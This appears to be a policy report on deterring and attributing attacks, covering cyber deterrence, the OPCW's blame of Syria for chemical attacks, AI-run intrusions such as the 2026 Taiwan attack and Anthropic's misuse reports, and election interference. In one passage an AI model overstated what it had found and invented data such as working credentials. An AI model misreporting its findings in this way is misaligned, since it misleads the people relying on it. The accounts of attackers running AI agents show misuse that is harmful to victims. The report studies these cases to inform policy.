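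### Attacks that never happened

A more optimistic view is that deterrence already works against the worst attacks. CSIS points out that states steal data constantly but rarely attack critical infrastructure. Lindsay argued that victims are more willing to punish serious attacks and might use military force after a deadly one. NATO has said that a sufficiently serious cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause. Attackers may therefore be avoiding the acts they expect others to punish.

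However, destructive attacks may also be rare because they are difficult, or because states gain little from them in peacetime. Hackers in the Chinese-linked campaign Volt Typhoon broke into American infrastructure, possibly to prepare for sabotage or to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. They may have held back from causing damage because they feared retaliation or were saving their access for a war.

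Nobody can settle this by counting attacks, because an attack that a government considers and abandons leaves no trace for investigators. The number they see depends on how many attacks the government considers, how many it abandons out of fear, and how many of the rest investigators detect. Three very different situations can produce the same count:

| Situation | Attacks considered | Abandoned out of fear | Carried out | Detected |
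|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective deterrence | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Little interest in attacking | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Good concealment | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

This *selection problem* also affects studies of public attribution. Governments tend to accuse the most persistent hackers, so accused states may hack more than others even if the accusations restrain them. This makes accusations look less effective than they are. Comparing the same state before and after an accusation can instead overstate the effect, because if governments make accusations after an unusually bad wave of attacks, hacking would probably have declined anyway. A study limited to sanctions that governments imposed would also omit threats of sanctions that worked without being carried out, possibly including the one against China in 2015.

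The speed cameras in Říčany avoided this problem because they also recorded the drivers who had slowed down. The equivalent for hacking would be a security service's own records of the operations it planned and cancelled. Without them, researchers must rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether attacks also fell against countries that made no threats. Chinese attacks did, which suggests another cause. Researchers can also look for signs that officials took a threat seriously, such as the Chinese reaction to Su Bin's arrest.

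### An AI agreement that only names violators

Suppose states agreed not to use AI agents against each other's power grids and to name any violator, but set no penalty in advance. Such an agreement would resemble the 2015 pledge. The United States took more than three years to accuse China of breaching it, then decided that trade talks mattered more than sanctions. A state considering a violation of the AI agreement could reasonably expect similar treatment.

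Being named does some harm in itself. With the detection and identification rates used earlier, A's chance of being named is 72%. If A's loss from embarrassment is 3, the expected loss is about 2, which is too little to deter an attack worth 10. The loss would have to be about 14 to deter the attack, even without any delay. Naming alone might be enough to deter minor violations that A hardly wants to commit.

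Accusations without penalties could even encourage other members to break the rule. Goldsmith and Williams argue that a government that publicises its losses and does nothing about them shows that it is poorly defended and unable or unwilling to retaliate. Hinck and Maurer cite an experiment at Israeli day-care centres, where parents arrived late more often after the centres introduced a fine for it, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. A state might similarly decide that access to a rival's grid is worth a critical statement from a dozen governments.

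Besides alerting A's leaders to unauthorised acts, naming would create more work for attackers and help defenders. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, hackers whose methods become public have to find out how they were exposed and may need to build new tools. The US National Security Agency found that defenders respond faster to a software weakness when the agency tells them which adversary is exploiting it.

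To deter an attack that A's leaders want, the agreement would need a penalty that A expects to face. Setting one in advance may be difficult. CSIS interviewed officials in several countries and concluded that most major powers would reject both a list of penalties and an international body to decide who is guilty, because they regard these as sovereign decisions. Each member could instead pass its own law requiring specific sanctions once its government finds that another member has broken the rule. Siebens and Pytlak consider treaties and domestic laws perhaps the most credible way for states to commit to a response. But a government that wanted to protect a trade deal could avoid the sanctions by never making the finding, unless the law also set a deadline for deciding.

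## What did the attribution of chemical attacks in Syria achieve?

Most major powers would probably reject an international body that decides who has broken an AI agreement, but the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have come close to creating such a body for chemical weapons. The convention, which took effect in 1997, bans making, possessing and using these weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether its 193 member states comply. Syria's government used poison gas many times during the civil war that began in 2011, and the OPCW eventually blamed it for several attacks. No other treaty organisation in modern times has assigned blame for a prohibited use of a weapon.

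### From confirming an attack to naming the attacker

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. A year earlier, President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. It held off after agreeing with Russia on a plan to remove Syria's chemical arsenal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that October, and other countries took away and destroyed the roughly 1,300 tons of chemicals and equipment it declared.

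Within months there were reports of attacks with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that becomes a prohibited weapon when used to harm people. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate. The mission could confirm that someone had used a chemical weapon, for example by dropping a gas cylinder on a town, but it had no authority to say who.

The UN Security Council filled this gap in August 2015 by unanimously creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together. According to *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* (Masterson, 2020), the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four of the six attacks it investigated. But it needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal. The mandate expired on 17 November 2017.

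For the next seven months, no dedicated international body could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Syrian helicopters dropped chlorine on the towns of Saraqib and Douma during this time. States that wanted attribution then turned to the OPCW's assembly, the Conference of the States Parties, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018, more than two-thirds of the members voting supported having the OPCW identify the perpetrators itself. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later, with about 33 attacks to consider.

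The team covers only Syria and cannot force anyone to give evidence. It establishes facts, but the OPCW's member states and the courts decide whether a state has violated the convention or a person has committed a crime.

### How the team reached its findings

The team names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the party was responsible. International commissions of inquiry usually apply this standard, which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information but not proof beyond reasonable doubt, as criminal courts do. The standard is not defined as a probability, so a government that wants to be 75% sure before it imposes a penalty still has to judge the evidence for itself. The team's reports set out much of that evidence, unlike most official accusations of hacking.

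The first report, OPCW (2020), covers three attacks on the rebel-held town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Investigators concluded that Syrian air force planes dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, and that a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the hospital roof on 25 March. The attacks affected at least 106 people. Syria refused to let the investigators in, so they worked from interviews, flight data, weapon fragments and laboratory tests.

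Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* explains that perhaps the most incriminating evidence came from samples the OPCW had kept from Syria's declared stockpile. Syria's production process left a distinctive impurity in one of its sarin ingredients. The Joint Investigative Mechanism had already found this impurity in samples from another attack, on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. When the new team tested bomb remains from Ltamenah, the results also matched the Syrian stockpile.

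The team was more cautious about individuals. It judged that such attacks happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it couldn't establish who had passed the orders to whom. Its findings were enough to penalize the state, but a prosecutor would need more evidence to charge individuals.

Syria called the team illegitimate, and Russia accused it of breaking the convention's rules on unbiased investigation. Syria and its allies also suggested that rebels had staged attacks to discredit the government. The team tested such claims, as in its fifth report, OPCW (2026), on a chlorine attack near the town of Kafr Zita. Chemists examined a gas cylinder that the OPCW had held since April 2017. They measured chloride in the corrosion inside it, looked for traces of reactive chlorine in its paint and examined what was left of its brass valve. The team used the results to assess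 whether someone could have staged the scene. It also reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and consulted outside specialists who had not worked on the case before. It concluded that a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian military unit, had dropped the cylinder, and that the gas had injured 35 people whom it could name.

Later evidence supports the team's work. In May 2026, after a change of government in Syria, OPCW inspectors found dozens of chemical munitions that the old government had never declared. They included aerial bombs of the type used in Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency. The find makes the claim that rebels staged the sarin attacks much harder to believe, though it doesn't prove who dropped any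 particular bomb.

### Why the reports took three to nine years

The delays in this table run from the attack to the report in which the team named a culprit. Other governments accused Syria of some of these attacks much sooner.

| Place | Attack | Report | Delay | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 3 years | Syrian air force |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months | Syrian air force |
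| Douma | 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 10 months | Syrian air force |
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 6 months | Islamic State |
| Kafr Zita | 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 4 months | Syrian air force |

The median time from attack to report is almost five years, compared with a little over seven months for the twelve cyber operations discussed earlier. In the power-grid example, a penalty stopped deterring state A if it came more than about two years and ten months after the attack. All five reports took longer than that, and any penalty based on them would come later still.

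Most of the delay had little to do with forensic difficulty. In the Ltamenah case, the Fact-Finding Mission reported in June 2018, 15 months after the attacks. Another year passed before the new team started work, and its investigation took about nine months.

News of the attack at Kafr Zita was public the next day, and the Fact-Finding Mission held its first interview, remotely, a day later. But the mission did not publish its conclusion that someone had used chlorine as a weapon until 31 January 2022. The identification team took up the case only in March 2024 and finished in less than two years. It had a long list of attacks to investigate and ordered them partly by severity and the quality of the available evidence.

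The attack on Khan Shaykhun came five days after the last one on Ltamenah. The Joint Investigative Mechanism was already at work and reported on Khan Shaykhun in October 2017, less than seven months after the attack. Khan Shaykhun also received far more international attention than Ltamenah, which probably helped. Even so, the comparison suggests that investigators who are in place with a mandate when a chemical attack happens can attribute it about as quickly as a disruptive cyberattack.

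### The air strikes of 2017 and 2018

The heaviest penalties came long before the OPCW team's reports. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase on 7 April 2017, three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. On 14 April 2018, a week after chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck several government sites, relying on their own intelligence. The OPCW team blamed Syria for the Douma attack almost five years later.

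Acting so quickly carried less risk of hitting an innocent party than it would after most cyberattacks. The chlorine in Douma had come from the air, and the rebels had no air force. *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), points out that the cylinders also looked almost identical to those from dozens of earlier attacks. The team later confirmed that the three governments had blamed the right side.

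The OPCW therefore carried out the impartial investigation, while the states that attacked Syria imposed the prompt penalty. Those states didn't need the OPCW to identify who was responsible, but many states that wanted an independent finding had to wait years for one. An AI agreement might work the same way if the victim were a powerful member. A weaker member, without its own intelligence or missiles, would depend much more on the official investigators.

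### Votes, sanctions and trials

*The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* traces the consequences of the team's first report inside the OPCW. Fadel Abdulghany, who wrote it, heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which gave the investigators data. In July 2020, three months after the report, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved in the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. The Council reasoned that if Syria had used sarin in 2017, it could not have declared everything in 2013, so proof of use was also proof of illegal possession.

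Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and that Russia, China and Iran were among those opposed. No member had received this penalty before.

The suspension of Syria's voting rights was a mild penalty. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic". It also came four years after the Ltamenah attacks. A government fighting for its survival would be very unlikely to give up a useful weapon to keep its vote.

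Sanctions on individuals were another penalty, but they did not always depend on the OPCW's findings. Adnan Abboud Hilweh, a Syrian general, was under international sanctions over the Ghouta attack, which none of the OPCW team's five reports covers. The sanctions did not bring him to court, and Syrian authorities arrested him in 2026, after the government he had served fell.

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government had good reason to expose what the old one had done. It gave the OPCW's team full access to the country, which the team had never had in an investigation before. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the government had arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Syria also added a production facility, two storage sites and other items to its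 declaration, and inspectors have verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

The OPCW restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision required Syria to first complete everything the Council had demanded, but 19 of the 26 questions about its declaration were still open. The members made an exception through a special decision, which they said set no precedent. They had made a complete declaration a condition for ending the penalty, and Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts that anyone will ever produce a fully accurate one.

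Criminal cases are only beginning. In August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced Assad to death in his absence, but for crimes against protesters in Daraa in 2011, not for chemical attacks. He is reportedly in Russia, which is unlikely to hand him over (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Syrian authorities have also arrested a former air force chief of staff, Jayez al-Moussa, in connection with abuses that include chemical attacks. In September they were preparing the first hearing for suspects linked to the weapons programme, according to CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026).

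The OPCW's findings may matter more in these trials than they did in The Hague. The team has to share its information with a UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors, and it documents how it handles each piece of evidence so that courts can use the evidence later. But the trials also have to be fair to be credible. Human Rights Watch found that the defendants tried in their absence in August did not appear to have had lawyers, and that the evidence seemed to contain little about what each of them had done.

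Deterrence depends on whether Syrian officers expected any of this when they launched the attacks. They would have had to expect that the government would fall and that investigators would have kept the evidence. That probably seemed unlikely in 2017 and 2018, when the government was winning the war.

### Did attribution prevent any attacks?

Schneider and Lütkefend confirmed 336 chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018, about 98% of them by the Syrian government and the rest by Islamic State. They counted an attack if at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources supported it. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counted fewer attacks, 222, but also attributed nearly all of them (217) to the government (*SNHR Welcomes the Outcome of the Fifth Report*, 2026).

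International investigators officially attributed only a small share of these attacks. The Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed the government for four, and the OPCW's team has blamed it for six (three at Ltamenah and one each at Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zita). These ten are about 3% of the government's attacks on the larger count and 5% on the smaller one. Penalties fell on the government as a whole, so it couldn't escape blame just because most attacks went uninvestigated. But once investigators had blamed it for several attacks, another attack added little to the punishment it could expect.

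The attacks continued after investigators began to assign blame. Those on Kafr Zita, Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun all happened while the Joint Investigative Mechanism was operating. The attack on Saraqib came less than four months after the mechanism's report on Khan Shaykhun. By then Russia had closed the mechanism down, so Syria's leaders may have expected no more such reports.

Threats of force have a mixed record. About 90% of the confirmed attacks came after the red-line crisis of August 2013. But the crisis led Syria to surrender its declared stockpile, and about nine in ten of the government's chemical attacks over the whole war used chlorine, which is cheap, legal to buy and much less deadly than sarin. This made an attack less likely to cause an international outcry. Medical workers and first responders counted 188 deaths from chlorine, far fewer than sarin caused in Ghouta in one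 night, although they treated more than 5,000 injured people. The threat may have pushed the government towards smaller attacks that other states were less likely to punish. But the government used sarin again in 2017, and it kept dropping chlorine after the American strike that April.

After Douma, the attacks nearly ceased. They had averaged about five a month for more than five years. In January 2019, Schneider and Lütkefend knew of no confirmed attack since 7 April 2018. The United States accused Syria of a chlorine attack in May 2019. By May 2020, their institute's count had risen by 13 to 349, though some of the 13 may be older attacks that researchers confirmed later. Even if all 13 were new, the rate would have fallen by about 90%.

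The team's reports can't have caused this fall, because the first one appeared two years after Douma. The decision to create the team, in June 2018, also came after the attacks had stopped. That decision could have helped keep attacks rare if commanders expected investigators to examine each new one, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

The military need for gas had also declined. Schneider and Lütkefend found that chemical attacks were part of a wider campaign of sieges and bombing, intended to make life unbearable for people in rebel areas until they surrendered. Douma was the last rebel-held town outside Damascus, and it surrendered shortly after the attack. The government then had no one left to drive out in and around the capital, where more than a third of all confirmed chemical attacks (123) had taken place.

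This explanation is incomplete, however. The north-west had seen another 123 attacks, and the government launched large offensives there in 2019 and early 2020 with hardly any reports of gas. It may not have needed gas by then, because it had strong Russian air support. Or the strikes of April 2018, which involved three countries and came only a year after the previous one, may have convinced Assad that another attack would do him more harm than good. The timing fits both explanations. If punishment did deter the government, it was most likely through air strikes within days of an attack, with the OPCW's reports playing at most a supporting role.

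Better evidence may exist, because Syria's security services kept meticulous records, many of which survived. If commanders ever dropped a plan to use chemical weapons because they feared investigation or missile strikes, the orders and minutes might show it.

### Features an AI agreement could copy

The Syrian case suggests that members of an AI agreement should not let a culprit's allies close an investigation. Russia could end the Joint Investigative Mechanism alone, but in the OPCW's Conference it was one of 15 states outvoted on Syria's rights. The agreement could let any member that believes it is a victim start an investigation, and require a large majority to stop one. Majority voting would not help in an agreement between only the United States and China, since either could block every decision, so they would have to give investigators a permanent mandate when they signed.

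The investigators should also be at work before the first violation. The identification team took a year to start after the 2018 vote, and cases piled up in the meantime. A team that already had staff, laboratories and agreed procedures could have begun on Ltamenah as soon as use was confirmed. It would also help if the same people could confirm a violation and name the violator. In Syria the identification team went back to evidence that the Fact-Finding Mission had already examined, and at Kafr Zita more than two years passed between the mission's report and the team's investigation. However, separating the two tasks gave the identification team a chance to find mistakes in the mission's work.

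Reference samples are the third feature worth copying. The OPCW could link the sarin to Syria because it already held material from Syria's stockpile. Members of an AI agreement might deposit fingerprints of their most capable models, or records of how they use them, with a neutral custodian, so that investigators could compare these with traces from an attack. But Syria handed over its stockpile under the threat of air strikes, and states would be reluctant to deposit anything that revealed what their military models can do.

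An AI agreement should set penalties in advance so that members don't have to negotiate each step, as they did in the year between the Ltamenah report and the suspension. The agreement would also need a realistic way to lift the penalties, so that a violator has a reason to cooperate while its government is still in power.

### Where the comparison fails

Chemical attacks leave a lot of evidence. For the Syrian attacks, investigators had craters, cylinders, soil, and patients with recognisable symptoms, and people could carry samples across the border to Turkey. Spotters also watched aircraft take off. An intrusion by an AI agent, however, leaves mostly data, which the intruder can delete or falsify.

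There were also unusually few suspects. In most of the attacks, evidence that the weapon had come from the air was enough to point strongly to the government. At Marea, where the attacker was an armed group, attribution took more than eight years, partly because investigators took up other cases first. An AI-run attack on a power grid could have many more suspects.

An attack with an open-weight model is more like a chlorine attack than a sarin attack. Anyone can buy chlorine, so its chemistry does not identify the user, whereas an impurity in Syria's sarin did. The team identified the chlorine attackers from the helicopters, the design of the cylinders and the military situation. Investigators of an AI attack would also need evidence beyond the model, such as the servers and the choice of target.

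Once investigators in Syria had found the gas, they easily showed that the attacks fell under the ban, but proving that an attacker used AI would be much harder.

Finally, Syria was poor and isolated, and few of the 87 states that voted against it had much to lose. Many members of an AI agreement would depend on the United States or China for trade, military protection or AI models, so assembling a majority against either would be much harder.

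## How fast do AI-run intrusions do harm, and how fast are they traced?

Governments took a median of just over seven months to name a culprit in the twelve cyber operations compared earlier. Most of those operations began before AI agents could run an intrusion. Agents can now do much of the damage within hours or days, as they did in an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026.

### Four days in Taiwan

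The attackers used freely available agent software to run up to eight AI agents at once, each with its own target or technique. The agents attacked in twelve waves over about four days in early July. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), they first mapped 21 connected government systems. They took over 85 employees' accounts, 84 of which also gave access to internal systems, and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then looked for weaknesses at the government's IT suppliers, the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

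The response took weeks. The times in this table assume that the attack began in the first week of July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | Agents carry out the attack | Up to 4 days |
| July | Government monitoring units detect it | Exact date not given |
| 20 July | A government institute starts issuing warnings | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 12 August | The Israeli security company Dream publishes a report | 5 to 6 weeks |
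| 13 August | Taiwan's digital ministry confirms the attack | 5 to 6 weeks |

Dream did not name the victim, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that the ministry then said the attack had come from an "overseas source" and that it had fully investigated the source, methods and scope. The ministry did not mention China or name a responsible party, so its statement was not an official attribution. If Taiwan took seven months, as was typical in the earlier cases, it would accuse someone in February 2027, after a delay more than 50 times as long as the attack.

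Experts suspect a Chinese operator, mainly because the attackers' working notes were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Dream also pointed to Traditional Chinese in other files, but Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, notes that Taiwanese government files normally look like this. Hogue-Spears thinks the evidence suggests that the operator works in Simplified Chinese and that the target would interest Beijing, but does not show that a state directed the attack.

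Dream could not determine which AI model the agents ran on. Its report is also inconsistent about whether the attackers left themselves a way back in. The summary says they installed backdoors, while the detailed account says a login requirement blocked one.

The use of AI, however, was unusually clear, because Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 files that the operation had produced. The files showed how the system divided work among the agents and checked their results. Investigators could therefore prove that the attackers had used AI without knowing who they were.

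People disagreed about how independently the agents had acted. Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* reports that experts called the attack fully autonomous. Dream called it "near-autonomous", and the ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. An agreement that banned only fully autonomous intrusions would invite this dispute after every attack, so it would be better to ban any intrusion in which agents do a substantial part of the work.

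### What a provider saw on its own service

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, noticed a spying campaign on its service in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and authorities. It published its accusation in November, about two months after noticing the campaign. Governments don't have to accept a company's technical attribution, but this one went further than anyone had publicly gone in the Taiwan case.

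The investigation did not prevent all the harm. A handful of the intrusions had succeeded, and evidence suggested that the group had passed its access to other teams. Banning the group's accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

Ten days is also long compared with how fast the agents work. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. If Anthropic had waited until the end of its investigation to ban anyone, the group could have taken data from many more databases.

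Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026:

- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach, they took login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.
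- A Russian-speaking criminal attacked around 30 AI companies in about four days. The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt at that failed.
- A group whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations. It took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.
- One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, many of them connected to European politics, and got inside at least 14.

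Anthropic stopped these operations, but most had already done serious damage. The report omits when the company first noticed each one, so readers can't tell from it how quickly a provider usually catches such misuse. But the activist worked for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and someone in the ShinyHunters case used one stolen key for about three weeks. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the customer who owns it.

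Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical misuse. Attacks it stopped at the first attempt are less likely to appear in such a report, which may make monitoring look slower than it usually is. But the report also can't include attacks Anthropic never noticed, or those that used other companies' models.

### What can still be undone

How much harm is still reversible when a government names the culprit depends on what the intruder was trying to do.

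| Purpose | Harm timeline | What the victim can still do months later |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | Hours to days | Change passwords, but not recall copied records |
| Extortion | Hours to days for the theft, longer for the threats | Refuse to pay, if the attackers are still waiting |
| Disruption | As little as one night | Restore service, but not what was lost meanwhile |
| Access for later use | Minutes to get in, but the damage may come much later | Prevent most of the damage by removing the intruder |

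*Theft* now happens quickly and on a large scale. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Chinese-linked hackers used an AI-powered tool to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days. Once data has been copied, the victim can't get it back, but the thief may take years to exploit it. The suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's report stole the software for a drone's vision system and worked out details of an unannounced product. If the manufacturer learns who has its designs, it can still change the product or warn its customers.

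*Extortion* gives the victim some time, because attackers who want money usually have to make a threat before they carry it out. That time may be short. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, then posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. The company's customers can replace the exposed payment cards but not their national identity numbers. Authorities can sometimes freeze a ransom or stolen funds, but automation makes this harder. North Korean hackers who stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency in late October probably used automation to move the money and cover their tracks.

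*Disruption* can be over before an investigation starts. In early November 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration at dozens of European grocery stores in one night and spoiled the food. Resetting the refrigerators the next morning would not save it. The attacks also affected blood banks in France. No clear evidence connects the attacks to AI, but they show how quickly a disruptive attack can do harm. Within days, a former FBI official called Russia "a reasonable first suspect", while others suggested links to Iran.

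*Access planted for later use* is the most favourable case for attribution. One Chinese-linked group needed only 15 minutes to get deep into a victim's systems, but access alone doesn't cause a blackout. If state A's agent sits in another state's grid for a year, the victim has a year to find and remove it, and engineers can do this without knowing who sent it. If the victim learns that A is responsible, it can warn A's leaders before the main harm occurs that it will blame them for any blackout. But quiet intrusions take the longest to discover, and removal can fail. The French-speaking activist tampered with a victim's backups, so restoring the system from them would have let the intruder back in.

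The speed of an attack affects deterrence indirectly, by letting the attacker do more before anyone reacts. In the grid example, a penalty that arrived after a year had an expected value of 14.7, which was enough to deter A from an attack worth 10, whether the attack took four days or four months. But if A's agents can hit two grids before anyone notices, and A expects the same penalty for two as for one, its gain is 20 and the threat no longer deters it. Doubling the penalty for two victims would raise the expected punishment to about 29 and deter A again. An agreement on AI-run intrusions therefore needs penalties that rise with the number of victims.

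### Does AI speed up attribution too?

Investigators use AI as well. Anthropic's team relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign against 30 organisations, which may be one reason the team mapped it in only ten days. The security company CrowdStrike linked the attacks on more than 200 organisations to a group it calls Vapor Panda within about five weeks of their start, although it isn't clear how much AI contributed.

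Agents also write a lot down, and this can help investigators even more. In the 2025 campaign, Claude automatically documented each stage of the attack, which let the operators resume their work after a break. Such records can reach outsiders:

- Dream reconstructed the Taiwan attack from the archive it found.
- The security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko found 585 files about an attack on Thailand's finance ministry on an exposed server in Hong Kong. As Lizzie Clark reports, the files included logs that an AI agent had generated.
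- Trend Micro used leaked conversations to date AI-assisted break-ins at six Mexican government bodies to the nine days from 27 December 2025 to 4 January 2026.

A human intruder would rarely leave such a complete account. But outsiders could read these records only because they leaked or because someone left them exposed. More careful attackers will protect or delete their files, and nobody knows how many already do, since their attacks are less likely to be discovered. The people drafting an agreement therefore can't assume that outsiders will be able to read a violator's records.

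AI analysis can also be wrong. In the 2025 campaign, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. An attacker discovers such an error by trying to log in, but if an AI model invents a connection between two servers, an investigator may not discover the error until after a government has accused the wrong state. People therefore have to check the important links in the evidence, which uses up some of the time AI saves.

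AI also removes some of the clues investigators rely on. For decades they treated sophisticated operations as a sign of state involvement and crude ones as the work of amateurs or petty criminals, according to Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an attack. Distinctive tools are also becoming less useful as evidence. The suspected Russian spies had agents rebuild their malicious programs whenever security software recognised them, while other attackers used publicly available tools. The language of an attacker's notes may soon be weak evidence too, because a model can write them in any major language.

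Whether a provider can help trace an intrusion depends on the model. Kang Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace than those using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the Chinese companies don't report criminal misuse of their products. If attackers run an open-weight model themselves, investigators have no provider to ask for help.

The biggest limitation is that AI mainly speeds up the technical work. Faster analysis of log files does little to shorten the legal and diplomatic steps that follow. Taiwan's ministry, for example, finished its investigation within six weeks but did not name a country. AI therefore seems likely to speed up technical attribution when attackers are careless or use a cooperative provider's model, but to have much less effect on official attribution.

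### Small groups with the reach of states

The French-speaking activist is the best example of how much one person can now do. The activist broke into at least 14 organisations and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of political donors and party members. The activist then combined it with data from older leaks, tens of millions of rows in all, and built a service that let anyone look up people connected to a political movement by name. Anthropic thinks campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Google has issued a similar warning, as Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

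This evidence comes from a few striking cases, and nobody has tested how the same attackers would have done without AI. Skill still matters. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream found that building a system that works at this level takes careful adjustment, more than "just" running a model. Cris Thomas of the code security company Semgrep told Reuters that a capable operator was in charge of the Taiwan attack. The AI agents exploited familiar security failures, and a government with better defences might have lost much less.

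States benefit from AI too. Lee cites the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. So small groups may not have caught up with states, but they can now carry out attacks that victims used to associate only with states, which makes attribution harder.

When there are more plausible suspects, a victim is less sure of any one of them. Evidence helps only if it fits one suspect better than the others. Simplified Chinese in an attacker's notes makes a mainland operator more likely, but it fits a military unit, a private contractor and a criminal gang about equally well, so it gives Taiwan little reason to suspect one more than another. Sanctions against the Chinese government would be justified only if the government was responsible.

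An operation run from the Chinese city of Changsha shows how hard it can be to tell these possibilities apart. Its operators targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several countries, and found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month. Anthropic called it espionage and said the material collected matched the priorities of state intelligence. But two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic could identify them as students partly because it could see how they used its model. A victim with only its own network records might well have concluded that a state agency was responsible.

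## Can election influence be attributed before the vote?

A government that takes seven months to trace a data theft can still punish the thief, and little about the theft will have changed. In an election, officials have to name the foreign state behind a fake video before the vote if people are to take that into account when deciding whom to believe. After the vote, officials can only punish the state, and the candidate it helped may already be in office.

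A candidate who wins with covert foreign help may also control the punishment. Suppose an agreement bans states from covertly using AI to influence each other's elections. In the grid example, a 60% chance of punishment after a year was enough to deter state A from an act worth 10 to it. But if A backs a candidate who has an even chance of winning, and whose government would punish A only 10% of the time, the chance of punishment falls to 35%. The expected punishment is then 8.6, which is less than 10, so A goes ahead. The agreement would work better if it left the penalty to members whose elections A did not try to influence.

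### From four months to one day

In April 2016 the US Democratic National Committee called in the security company CrowdStrike, which found two groups of intruders in the committee's network. On 14 June the committee and CrowdStrike publicly blamed Russian spies. A day later, officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, posing as a hacker called Guccifer 2.0, claimed responsibility for the break-in and began to release stolen documents. Other security companies soon confirmed CrowdStrike's attribution to Russia.

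The US government named Russia only on 7 October, 32 days before the vote. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* attributes much of the delay to the Obama administration's fear of appearing to intervene in the election. In August the FBI's director, James Comey, drafted a newspaper article blaming Russia, which officials discussed but never published. This silence helped the attackers because, with no official calling the leaks foreign interference, journalists could use the documents without dwelling on where they came from, and Donald Trump could suggest in a debate that the hacker might be Russia, China or someone weighing 400 pounds. Prosecutors charged twelve Russian officers in July 2018, 20 months after the election.

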